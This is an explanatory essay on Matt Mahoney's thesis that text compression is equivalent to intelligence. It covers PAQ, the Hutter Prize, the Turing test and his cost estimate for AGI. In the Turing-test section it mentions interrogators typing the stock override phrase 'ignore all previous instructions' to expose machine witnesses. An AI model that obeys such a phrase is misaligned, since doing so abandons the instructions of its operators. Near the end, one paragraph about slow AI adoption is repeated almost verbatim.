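# Matt Mahoney on intelligence as compression and the economics of AGI

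## Who Matt Mahoney is, and why he equates predicting text with intelligence

Matt Mahoney is a retired American computer scientist who works on data compression, which means storing information in fewer bits. He started PAQ, a family of open-source compression programs, and he runs a public ranking of programs by how small they can make a large sample of English text. Since 1999 he has argued that compressing text well and being intelligent are nearly the same problem, because both essentially consist of predicting what comes next. He has also argued that automating all human labor would cost about $1 quadrillion, that a closed program cannot improve itself into superintelligence, and that AI endangers people mainly by giving them what they want.

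Mahoney received his doctorate from the Florida Institute of Technology in 2003 and taught classes there through 2009, according to *Matt Mahoney's Home Page*. He then did compression research as a chief scientist at Ocarina Networks, which Dell bought in 2010, and stayed until 2015. *Ph.D. Dissertation Status* describes his doctoral plan, which was to estimate how many bits of information it would take to model a natural language such as English, so that people could judge whether an AI project was worth starting.

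Much of his writing on AI went to two mailing lists. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", covered superintelligent AI, transhumanism (the project of overcoming human limits through technology) and threats to human survival. Its first message dates from February 6, 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, started it as an offshoot of an older transhumanist list, the Extropians. One early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the big topic was artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Mahoney usually uses "AGI" to mean enough machine intelligence to do all paid human work. He pressed people on SL4 for demonstrations. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a working simulation of recursive self-improvement, in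 which a program makes a better version of itself and that version does the same.

The Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute sponsored the other list, AGI. It drew people who wanted to build machines with general intelligence, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and amateurs with their own theories. There, too, Mahoney tended to turn questions into questions about compression. In the thread *What would be the simplest system capable of recursive self improvement*, he wrote that finding such a system was equivalent to compressing code.

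### How a probability becomes a number of bits

A language model, in Mahoney's sense, is any rule that assigns a probability to every string of text. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved that the best possible code gives a symbol of probability p a length of log2(1/p) bits. An event with a one-in-two chance takes one bit, and an event with a chance of one in 1,024 takes ten. In *Data Compression Explained*, Mahoney (2010) applies this to the digits of π, assuming all ten digits are equally likely. Four bits are enough to code each digit, and giving some digits shorter codes lowers the average to 3.4 bits. Coding the digits in pairs lowers it to 3.36, and coding them in threes to 3.3253. No decodable code for that model can average fewer than log2(10), or about 3.3219, bits per digit.

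Arithmetic coding comes within one bit of the limit for the whole string, without any grouping. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the symbol that actually occurs, divides that share among the possible second symbols, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities predicted for the symbols that occurred, which is the probability of the whole string, P(s). Any binary fraction inside the interval identifies the string, and writing one down takes about log2(1/P(s)) binary digits. The decompressor recovers the text by running the same model and making the same divisions. Coding is therefore a solved problem, and any further improvement has to come from better predictions.

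In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a web page last revised in July 2009, Mahoney uses an example from speech recognition to show why the same predictions matter outside compression. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost alike, so the sound alone isn't enough to tell which one a speaker said. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a phrase s given a sound x is proportional to P(x|s)P(s). The first factor is about equal for the two phrases, so the choice depends mainly on the second, which the language model supplies. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model gives "recognize speech" a probability of 1 in 2^20, about one in a million, and "reckon eyes peach" 1 in 2^50. A compressor using that model encodes the first phrase in 20 bits and the second in 50. A speech recognizer using it would calculate that the first phrase is about a billion times more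 likely.

Shannon's limit holds only for a given model, and a better model can go far below it. Under a model that treats all ten digits as equally likely, the first million digits of π take 415,241 bytes, but programs as short as 52 bytes can print π. The length of the shortest program that outputs a string is the string's algorithmic complexity, or Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, the size of a translator from one language to the other.

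No program can compute this quantity for every string. If one could, a small program could use it to run through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits. But that small program would be much shorter than 10,000 bits, and by definition no program that short can print such a string. So there is no general way to confirm that a compressor has reached the limit. For example, a billion zero bytes under strong encryption have a very short description but look like random noise to anyone without the key.

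### From prediction to the Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge cannot tell, the machine passes. Mahoney claims that a good enough predictor of text would pass.

In the *Rationale*, Mahoney holds that what people say and write follows, by definition, some probability distribution P. Nobody can write P down, but people must know it implicitly, since any English speaker can tell that "roses are red" is more likely than "roses red are". A machine that could compute P(s) for any string s could answer a question q by finding the probability of each possible answer a as P(a|q) = P(qa)/P(q), the probability of the question followed by that answer, divided by the probability of the question. It would then draw its reply from that distribution. The "question" can be the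 entire conversation so far, which keeps the replies consistent with one another. If the judge and the human contestant both use P, and the judge can apply it to what the human and the machine write, then the machine's answers have exactly the same distribution as the human's, and the judge cannot tell the two apart.

The first premise, that people's writing follows some distribution, is close to a truism, but the distribution depends on who is writing, to whom and where. A perfect model of an encyclopedia would continue a question the way an encyclopedia would. In *Data Compression Explained* Mahoney answers that predicting dialogue and predicting ordinary prose are similar problems, since both take vast knowledge of the world. That is a fair point about the knowledge required, but weaker evidence that a model of prose would respond the way people do in dialogue.

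The third premise is plainly false of real people, and Mahoney had dealt with that from the start. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, a one-page conference paper, gave each party a separate distribution: L for the human's answers, M for the machine's and J for the judge's. The machine wins when

H_J(M) < H_J(L), where H_J(M) = −Σ M(x) log J(x).

H_J(M) is a cross entropy that measures how surprising, on average, the judge finds the machine's replies. The machine wins if it surprises the judge less than the real person does, and it can do that without matching the person. This can happen if the judge has a poor idea of how people answer. It can also happen if the judge has a perfect idea (J = L) and the machine always gives the most likely answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of people asked the color of roses answer "red" and 30%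 answer "white". A machine that always answers "red" causes the judge 0.51 bits of surprise on average, while a real person causes 0.88, so the machine wins. But it would be useless as a compressor, because it gives "white" no probability and therefore has no code for it. Mahoney concluded that ideal compression is a harder problem than passing Turing's test.

The *Rationale* makes the same case in words. If people differ, the judge will attribute the machine's oddities to normal variation. The machine also benefits if the judge fails to notice an answer that no person would give. Both points assume that the judge considers only how human a reply seems. A judge who also has some idea of how machines reply can compare how likely a person and a machine are to give the same answer, and might well grow suspicious of a witness who says "red" every time. A skilled judge of this kind may do better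 than chance against an imperfect machine, but not against one with M = L.

The 1999 paper also reported an experiment in which Mahoney ran seven compressors on Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd* and on copies with pairs of letters, words or phrases swapped. The swaps were reversible and left the file's size and information content unchanged, so a program that used no patterns of language should have compressed the copies as well as the original. He found that the better compressors made more use of grammar and meaning, which the swaps disrupted. None came close to human performance. The best program needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland*, while experiments with human guessers had estimated the true figure for English narrative at 1.3 or less.

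### What prediction leaves out

People are much better at language than the software of 1999, yet they cannot compress a page of text, which seems to count against equating text prediction with intelligence. Mahoney replies that people can do the hard part, telling likely strings from unlikely ones, but fail at the clerical part. Decompressing a file requires exactly the same probabilities that were used to compress it. No two people agree exactly on every string, one person's estimates drift with learning and forgetting, and neurons are noisy, whereas a computer can repeat its calculation exactly. Mahoney's reply seems right, because the objection concerns how exactly people can repeat their predictions, not how well they predict.

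A more serious objection is that people learn some things without words. Most people, for example, learned that the sky is blue by looking at it. Mahoney answers that a blind person can give the correct color after hearing it from someone else, and that people can apparently learn through words anything a verbal test can examine. Swimming and recognizing a face or a new smell are different, but he sees no way to test those verbally either. He offered this as an impression, and in 2009 he still called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabeled text alone.

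Mahoney limits his claim that compression is as hard as AI to "text-based AI", meaning systems that read or write language, and explicitly excludes other kinds, such as vision and robotics. That is consistent, but it means his argument doesn't cover all of AGI as he defines it, since a lot of paid work requires eyes and hands.

Predicting text also doesn't give a system goals. In *Data Compression Explained*, Mahoney quotes Turing's imagined dialogue, in which the witness takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621 instead of 105721. A perfect predictor of human answers would reproduce such mistakes, which would help it pass as a person but make it a bad calculator. Nothing in P distinguishes the answer a person would give from the answer somebody needs. Mahoney accepted at least part of this in the August 2006 version of the *Rationale*, where he wrote that solving the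 language-modeling problem is different from building a model for a particular purpose, and that collecting the knowledge for an application is another separate problem.

Mahoney bases his account of intelligence with goals on a theorem by Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who later funded a prize for compressing Wikipedia text. Hutter considered an agent that exchanges messages with an unknown environment, which can be anything a computer could simulate, and receives a numerical reward. He proved that the agent does best if it guesses, after each message, that the environment runs on the shortest program consistent with everything observed so far. He named this strategy AIXI. Finding that program is the same as ideally compressing the agent's history, so Mahoney put the theorem under the heading "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence".

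That heading is too strong for real programs. AIXI is not computable. A version that limits the environment's running time t and program length l is computable, but it takes time proportional to t·2^l. For a program of just 100 bytes, 2^l is 2^800, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. "Best" here also means best on average over all environments, each weighted by 2^−|M|, where |M| is the length in bits of the program M that describes it. The set-up therefore assumes a preference for short explanations. Mahoney calls the theorem a proof of Occam's razor, though in the same book he grants that nobody has proved this weighting right and that people accept it because it works. The theorem also covers only the ideal case, so it does not show that of two actual compressors, the one with the 2% smaller output would earn more reward at anything. Compression handles AIXI's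 learning, which is a large part of the job, but AIXI's goal comes from outside, as a reward signal, and it must still choose actions.

### The test itself

Mahoney (2025), in *The Future of AI*, recalls his 1999 proposal that "all you need to pass the Turing test is text prediction". By 2025 language models had come close enough to passing for a proper trial. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each round an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the person being questioned.

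The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Each language model was told to convince the interrogator that it was human and was given background such as recent news. In some rounds GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also told to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The analysis covers 1,023 games. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win half its games.

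| Machine witness | Wins among undergraduates | Wins among Prolific workers | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and a fixed fifteen minutes. GPT-5, which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games with the persona prompt, LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%. Mahoney's rule in *Data Compression Explained* is that a machine has AI if judges cannot pick it out 70% of the time after ten minutes. In the fifteen-minute games, judges were right about GPT-5 only 41% of the time.

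So machines whose core skill is predicting text do pass. It is harder to say whether prediction alone was enough. These models learn from the statistics of text and then from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards some replies over others. Jones and Bergen did not test any model that had gone through only the first stage. The second stage may have helped the models follow the persona instructions, or it may have hurt their performance by giving them the manner of a helpful assistant, which they then had to hide.

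The persona prompt is less of a problem for Mahoney than it might seem, because in his formula a prompt is part of q, the text on which the prediction depends. A model of millions of writers needs a prompt to specify which of them to imitate, whereas a human witness already has a personality. Still, with the bare prompt, which included the facts that it was in a Turing test and had to seem human, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. An ideal predictor would not have needed the tips about slang. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out how to do so.

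The 73% figure matters most for the theory, because a machine with M = L would have scored 50%. GPT-4.5 beat the real people it was up against. Mahoney's 1999 inequality allows for this case, in which the judge finds the machine less surprising than the human. Jones and Bergen explain the result in nearly the same terms, as a better fit to the interrogator's internal model of how people behave. The details also support the worry about judges who know something about machines. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried stock tricks such as "ignore all previous instructions", though few did, and these may simply have been the more skillful players. Undergraduates, who could quiz each other about campus life, were harder to fool than the Prolific workers.

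All this supports the claim that good prediction is enough to pass the Turing test, but it also weakens the case for using the test to measure intelligence. Interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and made small talk in 61%. A 1960s script did as well as GPT-4o. Mahoney also had practical reasons to want a different measure. Results that depend on human judges are expensive to collect and vary from judge to judge, whereas anyone can check the size of a compressed file.

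## How he measured it: PAQ, the text benchmark and the Hutter Prize

Mahoney has been writing compressors since the late 1990s and ranking other people's since 2006. If predicting text is most of intelligence, the ranking should place more intelligent programs higher. Whether it does depends very much on the rules and on how the leading programs make files smaller.

### How PAQ compresses a bit

PAQ programs use context mixing, which combines many small models' predictions of the next bit and gives the most weight to the models that have been most accurate so far. A letter is eight bits, so it takes eight rounds of prediction. Each round has four steps.

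1. Each model looks at a different part of the preceding text, such as the last two letters, the last five, or the current word and the one before it. From what followed that context earlier in the file, it estimates the probability that the next bit is a 1.
2. A small neural network, the mixer, combines these estimates into one probability.
3. An arithmetic coder uses that probability to write the actual bit.
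4. The program corrects the mixer's weights in light of the actual bit and updates each model's statistics.

The decompressor starts from the same state and makes the same corrections after each bit it recovers, so the compressed file doesn't have to contain the weights.

Mahoney calls the second step logistic mixing. If model i estimates the probability of a 1 as pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, the combined probability is

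p = squash(Σ wᵢ stretch(pᵢ)), where stretch(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) and squash(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Stretching gives values far from zero to probabilities near 0 or 1, so a nearly certain model has more influence than one close to guessing. Suppose two models estimate 0.9 and 0.6, and each has a weight of 0.5. The stretched values are 2.197 and 0.405, their weighted sum is 1.301, and squashing that gives 0.786. If the bit is a 1, encoding it takes log2(1/0.786), or about 0.35 bits, compared with 0.42 bits for a plain average of the two estimates, 0.75. If the bit is a 0, encoding it with the mixed estimate takes 2.22 bits.

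The program then adds η(y − p)stretch(pᵢ) to each weight, where y is the actual bit and η is a small learning rate. If η = 0.01 and the actual bit is 1, the first weight rises to 0.5047 and the second to 0.5009. The first rises more because its model gave a higher probability to a 1. This rule shifts the weights in the direction that would have most quickly reduced the number of bits needed to encode y.

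Mahoney's neural compressors of 2000 used a single network to predict each bit directly from the recent text. *The PAQ Data Compression Programs* tracks the progress of later versions on the Calgary corpus, a standard set of 14 files totaling 3,141,622 bytes. The common program gzip compresses the set to 1,021,863 bytes. The early neural program P12 reduced it to 831,341, and PAQ1 to 716,704. PAQ6, which took a weighted average of its models' predictions and shifted weight toward the most accurate models, reached about 648,000. PAQ7 introduced the neural mixer, and PAQ8L reached 594,857. The mixer doesn't account for all of the improvement, since later versions also had more models and used more memory.

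PAQ is open source, and other programmers did much of this work. Byron Knoll's cmix combines models from PAQ8 with many others and adds an LSTM, a kind of neural network that retains information from earlier in the text. The version in Mahoney's ranking took a week and 31 GB of memory to compress one gigabyte.

### Why a gigabyte of Wikipedia

The Large Text Compression Benchmark ranks compressors on enwik9, the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia dump of March 3, 2006. Mahoney writes in *Large Text Compression Benchmark* that its purpose is to encourage research in AI and language processing, not to find the best all-round compressor. That is why the test file contains no photographs or software. Mixed data would have led programmers to write a special model for each file type, and the existing benchmarks contained little text.

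Mahoney picked Wikipedia because many people had edited it and it covered a vast body of knowledge. A multilingual file would have encouraged more general learning methods, and perhaps translation, but a machine can pass the Turing test in one language. He chose English because it was the most widely used language on the internet, and admitted he was biased.

The file is this size for several reasons. A person who spends several hours a day reading, writing, talking or listening processes about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime. At one bit per character, a gigabyte compresses to a billion bits. Turing thought a machine would need that much memory to pass his test, and one psychologist estimated that people retain the same amount in long-term memory. Mahoney also worried that a much larger file would let programs judge a sentence by counting how often it had occurred. People can judge sentences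 they have never seen, and he wanted programs that could learn to do that from a similar amount of text.

Programs must restore the file exactly, even though people remember the gist of a page and forget the wording. Testing for gist would have required human judges. Mahoney also thought it would make little difference, because if there are 1,000 ways to write a sentence, recording which one the writer used takes only about 10 bits. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a page of questions and answers, adds that a program can always store the gist and then a list of corrections.

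The score includes the size of the decompressor, since otherwise a programmer could hide all of enwik9 in the decompressor and submit an empty compressed file. Keeping the test data secret would also have prevented this, but Mahoney wanted anyone to be able to check the results. He limited the data but not time or memory, because the best programs were already straining the computers of 2006 and he expected hardware to improve.

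### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter's prize started in 2006 with enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the same file. In 2020 Hutter moved it to enwik9 and raised the fund from €50,000 to €500,000. Unlike the benchmark, the prize limits computing resources. Its rules allow 10 GB of memory, 100 GB of disk and no graphics processor. The time limit is 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on a standard speed test. On one core of the committee's Intel laptop, the limit is about 49 hours. The score also includes the compressor, so the same program can have slightly different totals on the two lists.

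The award is Z(L − S)/L, where Z is the fund, L the previous record and S the new one. An entry must improve the record by at least 1%, and payments do not reduce the fund. The latest winner cut the record by 1.59% and earned €7,950.

Committee members, including Mahoney, cannot win prize money, and they may publish compressors only when no entry is awaiting a decision. Hutter decides the awards, while Mahoney runs tests and may help entrants meet the technical rules, for example by compiling their code for Windows. In *Re: HKCP Time*, Mahoney (2021) reported that one entry had restored enwik9 correctly after nearly 54 hours.

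The Hutter Prize's first baseline was Mahoney's own paq8f. The prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists eight awards since then, totaling €37,895.

| Date | Program | Author | File | Total bytes | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | paq8f | Matt Mahoney | enwik8 | 18,324,887 | baseline |
| September 2006 | paq8hp5 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 17,073,018 | €3,416 |
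| May 2007 | paq8hp12 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 16,481,655 | €1,732 |
| May 2009 | decomp8 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 15,949,688 | €1,614 |
| November 2017 | phda9 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik8 | 15,284,944 | €2,085 |
| July 2019 | phda9 v1.8 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | enwik9 | 116,673,681 | baseline |
| May 2021 | starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | enwik9 | 115,352,938 | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | Saurabh Kumar | enwik9 | 114,156,155 | €5,187 |
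| February 2024 | fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | enwik9 | 112,578,322 | €6,911 |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | enwik9 | 110,793,128 | €7,950 |

Two later programs, cmix-lex and cmix-obias, do not appear to have won. Neither was on the prize's list in June 2026, and there has been no sign of an award to either since. Both descend from fx2-cmix, and ultimately from PAQ. According to the cmix-obias project page, fifteen optimizations made it 76% faster, which left time for a larger LSTM within the limit. The program also includes 23,002 bytes of pretrained weights.

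Bowery (2026), in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, reported a 30-fold increase in the rate of entries for the committee to judge and began testing a tool to build, run and check them.

### Results, and the human figure

On the text benchmark, which doesn't have the prize's limits, the top entry in March 2026 was a different kind of program, nncp by Fabrice Bellard. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and it learns as it compresses. It predicts some text, encodes it and adjusts its weights. The decompressor repeats the same training. These are some entries from the ranking at that time.

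| Program | Total bytes | Bits per byte | Time to compress | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nncp v3.2 | 107,261,318 | 0.86 | 67 hours | 7.6 GB |
| cmix v21 | 108,244,767 | 0.87 | 173 hours | 31 GB |
| fx2-cmix | 110,351,665 | 0.88 | 76 hours | 8.8 GB |
| paq8px | 125,099,359 | 1.00 | 81 hours | 28 GB |
| lpaq9m, with a dictionary | 144,054,338 | 1.15 | 14 minutes | 1.5 GB |
| gzip | 322,630,796 | 2.58 | 2 minutes | 1.6 MB |

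Other programs have since overtaken nncp. *tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a transformer that reached 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte, and entered the ranking in second place on September 7. By November 21, *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) counted a dozen programs that could beat it. All were hybrids that did not rely on a neural network alone.

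In 1950 Shannon had people guess a text one character at a time, and from their guesses he estimated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. Mahoney simulated the same game with models whose true bits per character he knew, and estimated that English carries about 1 bit. By that estimate, the ten best programs as of March 2026 had passed human level.

That conclusion is premature because the texts differ. Shannon used only 26 letters and a space. Mahoney found that punctuation and capitals add about 0.25 bits per character, which makes the human target easier to beat. Wikipedia's very predictable tags lower the average, and its nearly random user IDs raise it. People also came to Shannon's game knowing English, whereas nncp's score includes the extra bits it needed while learning it. Mahoney wrote in 2006 that nobody had measured how well people predict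 this particular file, and without that figure we can't tell which programs, if any, have beaten them.

Mahoney also found, after testing thousands of versions of some 200 programs, that prediction improves only with the logarithm of computing time and memory, so each doubling helps about as much as the one before. For example, of two context-mixing programs in the table, cmix took about 700 times as long as lpaq9m and used about 20 times the memory to produce output that was 25% smaller.

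He calls this evidence, not proof. The trend covers programs that use from a few bytes to 32 GB of memory and from one to a million operations per byte. He estimates that if language uses a tenth of the brain, human-level prediction would take 10^13 bits of memory and 10^14 operations per character. That is about 40 times the most memory he tested, but 100 million times the most computation. A logarithmic trend also can't continue forever, since no program can compress a file below its true information content. The programs differ in design as well as in resources, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of either.

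### Large language models and the size rule

Pretraining, the first stage in making a large language model, adjusts the model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to a large body of text. Greene (2026) points out in *Compression and Intelligence* that this is the same as minimizing the number of bits needed to encode that text. Companies therefore ended up training models to minimize the quantity Mahoney had proposed to measure, though they had no interest in saving disk space.

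Delétang and colleagues demonstrated the connection in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) by using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, to compress enwik9 to 8.3% of its size. That is about 83 MB, compared with 107 MB for nncp. But at two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 140 GB, 140 times the size of the original file. Mahoney's rule counts the size of the decompressor, including the weights, so Chinchilla would rank below a program that left the file uncompressed.

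Smaller pretrained models have the same problem. Bellard's *ts_zip* uses one with 169 million parameters and compresses enwik9 to 135,443,237 bytes. A commenter in the online discussion *Fabrice Bellard's TS Zip (2024)* puts the download at 159,228,453 bytes. The total, about 295 MB, is only a little better than gzip's. Even with the model left out, ts_zip beats cmix on the first 100 million bytes, by 13.8 MB to 14.6 MB, but loses on the full billion, by 135 MB to 108 MB. Pretraining on English helps most at the start, and by the end cmix has learned a great deal from the file itself.

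*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combines a pretrained model of 135 million parameters with context models. Tacconelli reports 0.94 bits per byte on enwik8, against 1.17 for cmix on Mahoney's list, but the weights take up about 500 MB, five times the size of the file. On *Alice in Wonderland*, the program needs 0.92 bits per character, against 1.86 for the best program in Mahoney's 1999 paper. Some of that improvement may come from memorization, since a famous old book is likely to be in any large training set. Tacconelli also tested a document published after the model's training ended and got 0.72. That is only one document, but it suggests that the gains don't come only from having seen the text before.

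So the size rule measures how well a program learns from one gigabyte when any knowledge it starts with must save at least as much space as it takes up. The program tufazip, by He, uses 4.33 MB of its 105.39 MB for weights trained in advance. It copies two trained layers into twelve, and all twelve keep learning as it reads. It needs two Nvidia B200 processors and about a week.

Learning from little data is part of intelligence, and people are good at it, but AI has mostly improved in other ways. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* calculates that a model one terabyte larger, saving 0.01 bits per byte, would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings offset its added size. It argues that the contest has therefore had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in 20 years. It proposes ignoring size and scoring programs on future changes to Wikipedia, which no model could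 have memorized. Entrants would earn credit only for improving on the current champion's predictions. This would let large models compete, but the organizers would have to run the test repeatedly, whereas enwik9 is a fixed file that anyone can check.

The best evidence for Mahoney's thesis comes from a study that didn't apply the size rule. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues compared about 30 language models and found that average scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics rose almost linearly with how well the models compressed outside text. Mahoney predicted this relationship, but it is a correlation among models of broadly the same kind, so it is little help in comparing a chatbot with cmix. His argument against larger files has held up less well, because models trained on vastly more than a gigabyte can handle sentences they have never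 seen and do far more than count phrases.

### Why a top compressor cannot hold a conversation

The score counts every bit saved, however the program saved it. The prize's question page gives a passage about HTML and XML with twelve words missing. A program can fill some of the gaps by copying words from nearby, while others require grammar, and one, the number "two", requires some idea of counting. The release notes for *fx2-cmix* list a better order for the Wikipedia articles and a new way of transforming the site's markup among the main changes, alongside more language processing. Reordering articles helps the program find repeated material sooner, but would be of no use in a conversation. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, asks whether the winners are learning syntax, meaning or just formatting, and suspects that the recent ones, unlike PAQ8, are overfitted to enwik9.

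Prediction errors also do less harm in compression than in conversation. After every prediction, the compression program receives the true next bit and continues from it. A program writing its own reply has to continue from its own output, so one bad guess can lead to another. enwik9 is also encyclopedia text, with few examples of one person answering another.

Mahoney has not claimed otherwise for these programs. He described the top PAQ-style models as having roughly a toddler's command of language, able to group words that occur near each other or play similar grammatical roles, but lacking the grammar needed for mathematics, software or complicated sentences. This description fits nncp less well, because nncp has the same basic design as a chatbot and learns by the same kind of prediction. It lacks a chatbot's scale, its much larger and more varied body of text, and the later training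 that turns a predictor into an assistant.

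## What it would cost to automate all work, and his design for a distributed AGI

In 2013 Mahoney estimated that automating all human labor would cost $1 quadrillion, or a thousand trillion dollars. The estimate covers several billion human-level intelligences, enough to do everybody's job, rather than one machine as capable as one person. He writes that most of the cost would come from collecting a billion bits of knowledge from each person at the speed people can speak or type.

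### Hardware, software and knowledge

Mahoney divides the cost of AGI into these three parts and points out that Moore's law, the long trend toward more transistors on a chip, lowers only the cost of hardware. He doesn't expect a cheap way to avoid the other two costs, partly because he thinks a closed program can't become superintelligent by improving itself.

Software is the smallest part of the cost. In a 2019 message to the AGI list, Mahoney wrote that programmers had produced about ten lines of code a day since 1950. He also estimated that human DNA holds as much information as 300 million lines of code, which is a rough guide to how much a brain starts with before it learns anything. At ten lines a day, writing that much code would take 30 million days, or 120,000 working years. Assuming a programmer costs $100,000 a year, that comes to $12 billion, about a thousandth of one percent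 of the total. AI coding tools have since made programmers faster, but this barely changes the total because software was such a small part of it.

Mahoney's benchmark is a gigabyte of language, about a lifetime's worth, which at one bit per character matches the billion bits of knowledge per person. The cost of collecting that knowledge depends on how fast people convey it and how much they are paid. Mahoney puts speech at 150 words a minute, or about 15 characters a second, which gives 15 bits a second. Typing is slower. The following calculation is an illustration, not his own breakdown, and assumes 10 bits a second, $5 an hour and 7 billion people.

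- 10^9 bits ÷ 10 bits per second = 10^8 seconds, or about 27,800 hours
- 27,800 hours × $5 = about $139,000 per person
- $139,000 × 7 billion people = about $970 trillion

At 2,000 hours a year, 27,800 hours is 14 years of full-time talking. So if people earn their usual wage for being interviewed, replacing one worker costs 14 years of that worker's pay. Higher wages raise the cost and the savings by the same proportion. Replacing a worker this way would be a poor investment for most individual jobs unless the machine can also use what it learns from one person to do other people's work.

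The total depends heavily on how often it can do so. Suppose part of what each person knows is common knowledge or already written down, so only the rest has to come from that person.

| Share of knowledge to collect from each person | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 100% | $970 trillion |
| 10% | $97 trillion |
| 1% | $9.7 trillion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion |

Ben Goertzel raised this problem in a reply to Mahoney on the AGI list in February 2019. He said that face-recognition systems had learned from huge numbers of photos at once, not at the speed of speech, and that AI would learn by reading the web once it could handle language well enough.

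Goertzel was right. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At four characters per token and one bit per character, that is 60 trillion bits, or what 60,000 people know by Mahoney's measure. This is less than a hundred-thousandth of the amount he proposed to collect, and Meta didn't need people to dictate it. Yet models trained on this kind of text can do a lot of skilled work. Either people's knowledge overlaps enormously or most of it has little to do with their jobs, and in either case the estimate is too high.

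Mahoney's argument is strongest for private and tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which of a shop's customers pay late or how a particular machine sounds just before it jams. A model can't learn this from any amount of public text. But people needn't stop work for 14 years to explain it. Employers can record emails, calls and screens while people work, which reduces privacy but adds little to wages, and people already tell chatbots about their work in return for answers.

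Hardware, however, may cost more than Mahoney's breakdown implies. In 2019 he estimated that a brain performs 10^25 operations in a lifetime, which is about 4 × 10^15 a second over 80 years. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so four would match one brain on this measure. If 3.5 billion people work 2,000 hours a year and the chips run day and night, replacing all the workers would take about 3.2 billion chips. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost $80 trillion, not counting electricity, buildings or robots. The world is likely to have the equivalent of about 100 million H100s by 2030.

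This estimate is very crude, because an operation in a chip is not equivalent to one in a brain, and chips keep getting cheaper. Still, $80 trillion is about what it would cost to collect knowledge if only a tenth of it has to come from each individual, so knowledge is no longer clearly the main expense.

### Jobs and wages

Mahoney compared the cost of automating all work with what the world pays people to do it. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, collected in *All of MattMahoney's Comments + Replies*, he put that pay at $70 trillion a year. By 2019 he was using $87 trillion, growing by 3% to 4% a year. Both figures are close to gross world product at the time, which includes profits and rents as well as pay, so they overstate what employers could save.

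In December 2025 Mahoney suggested that the high cost might now be obvious, because AI had been around for three years and "has yet to put a dent in the job market". Even if that is true, it doesn't show that automation costs $1 quadrillion, because slow adoption of inexpensive AI could have much the same effect on employment. Companies take years to reorganize their work around a new technology, and some may not trust AI with tasks it can already do.

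Even if AI has not reduced employment, that doesn't show that automation costs $1 quadrillion. Companies take years to reorganize their work around a new technology, and some may not trust AI with tasks it can already do. Employment figures would look much the same whether automation is expensive or is cheap but adopted slowly.

Mahoney also expects technological change to keep creating new and better-paid jobs for a while, as machines make goods cheaper and people spend the savings on other things. The economist Pascual Restrepo has modeled a world in which AGI can do all the work that is essential to growth. People may still have jobs, but computing power limits what they earn. A worker in an essential job is worth the computing power that an employer saves by using a person. In jobs that the economy could grow without, pay can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to automate them.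 For example, if computing could do an hour of bookkeeping for $2, a bookkeeper could not charge more than $2 an hour.

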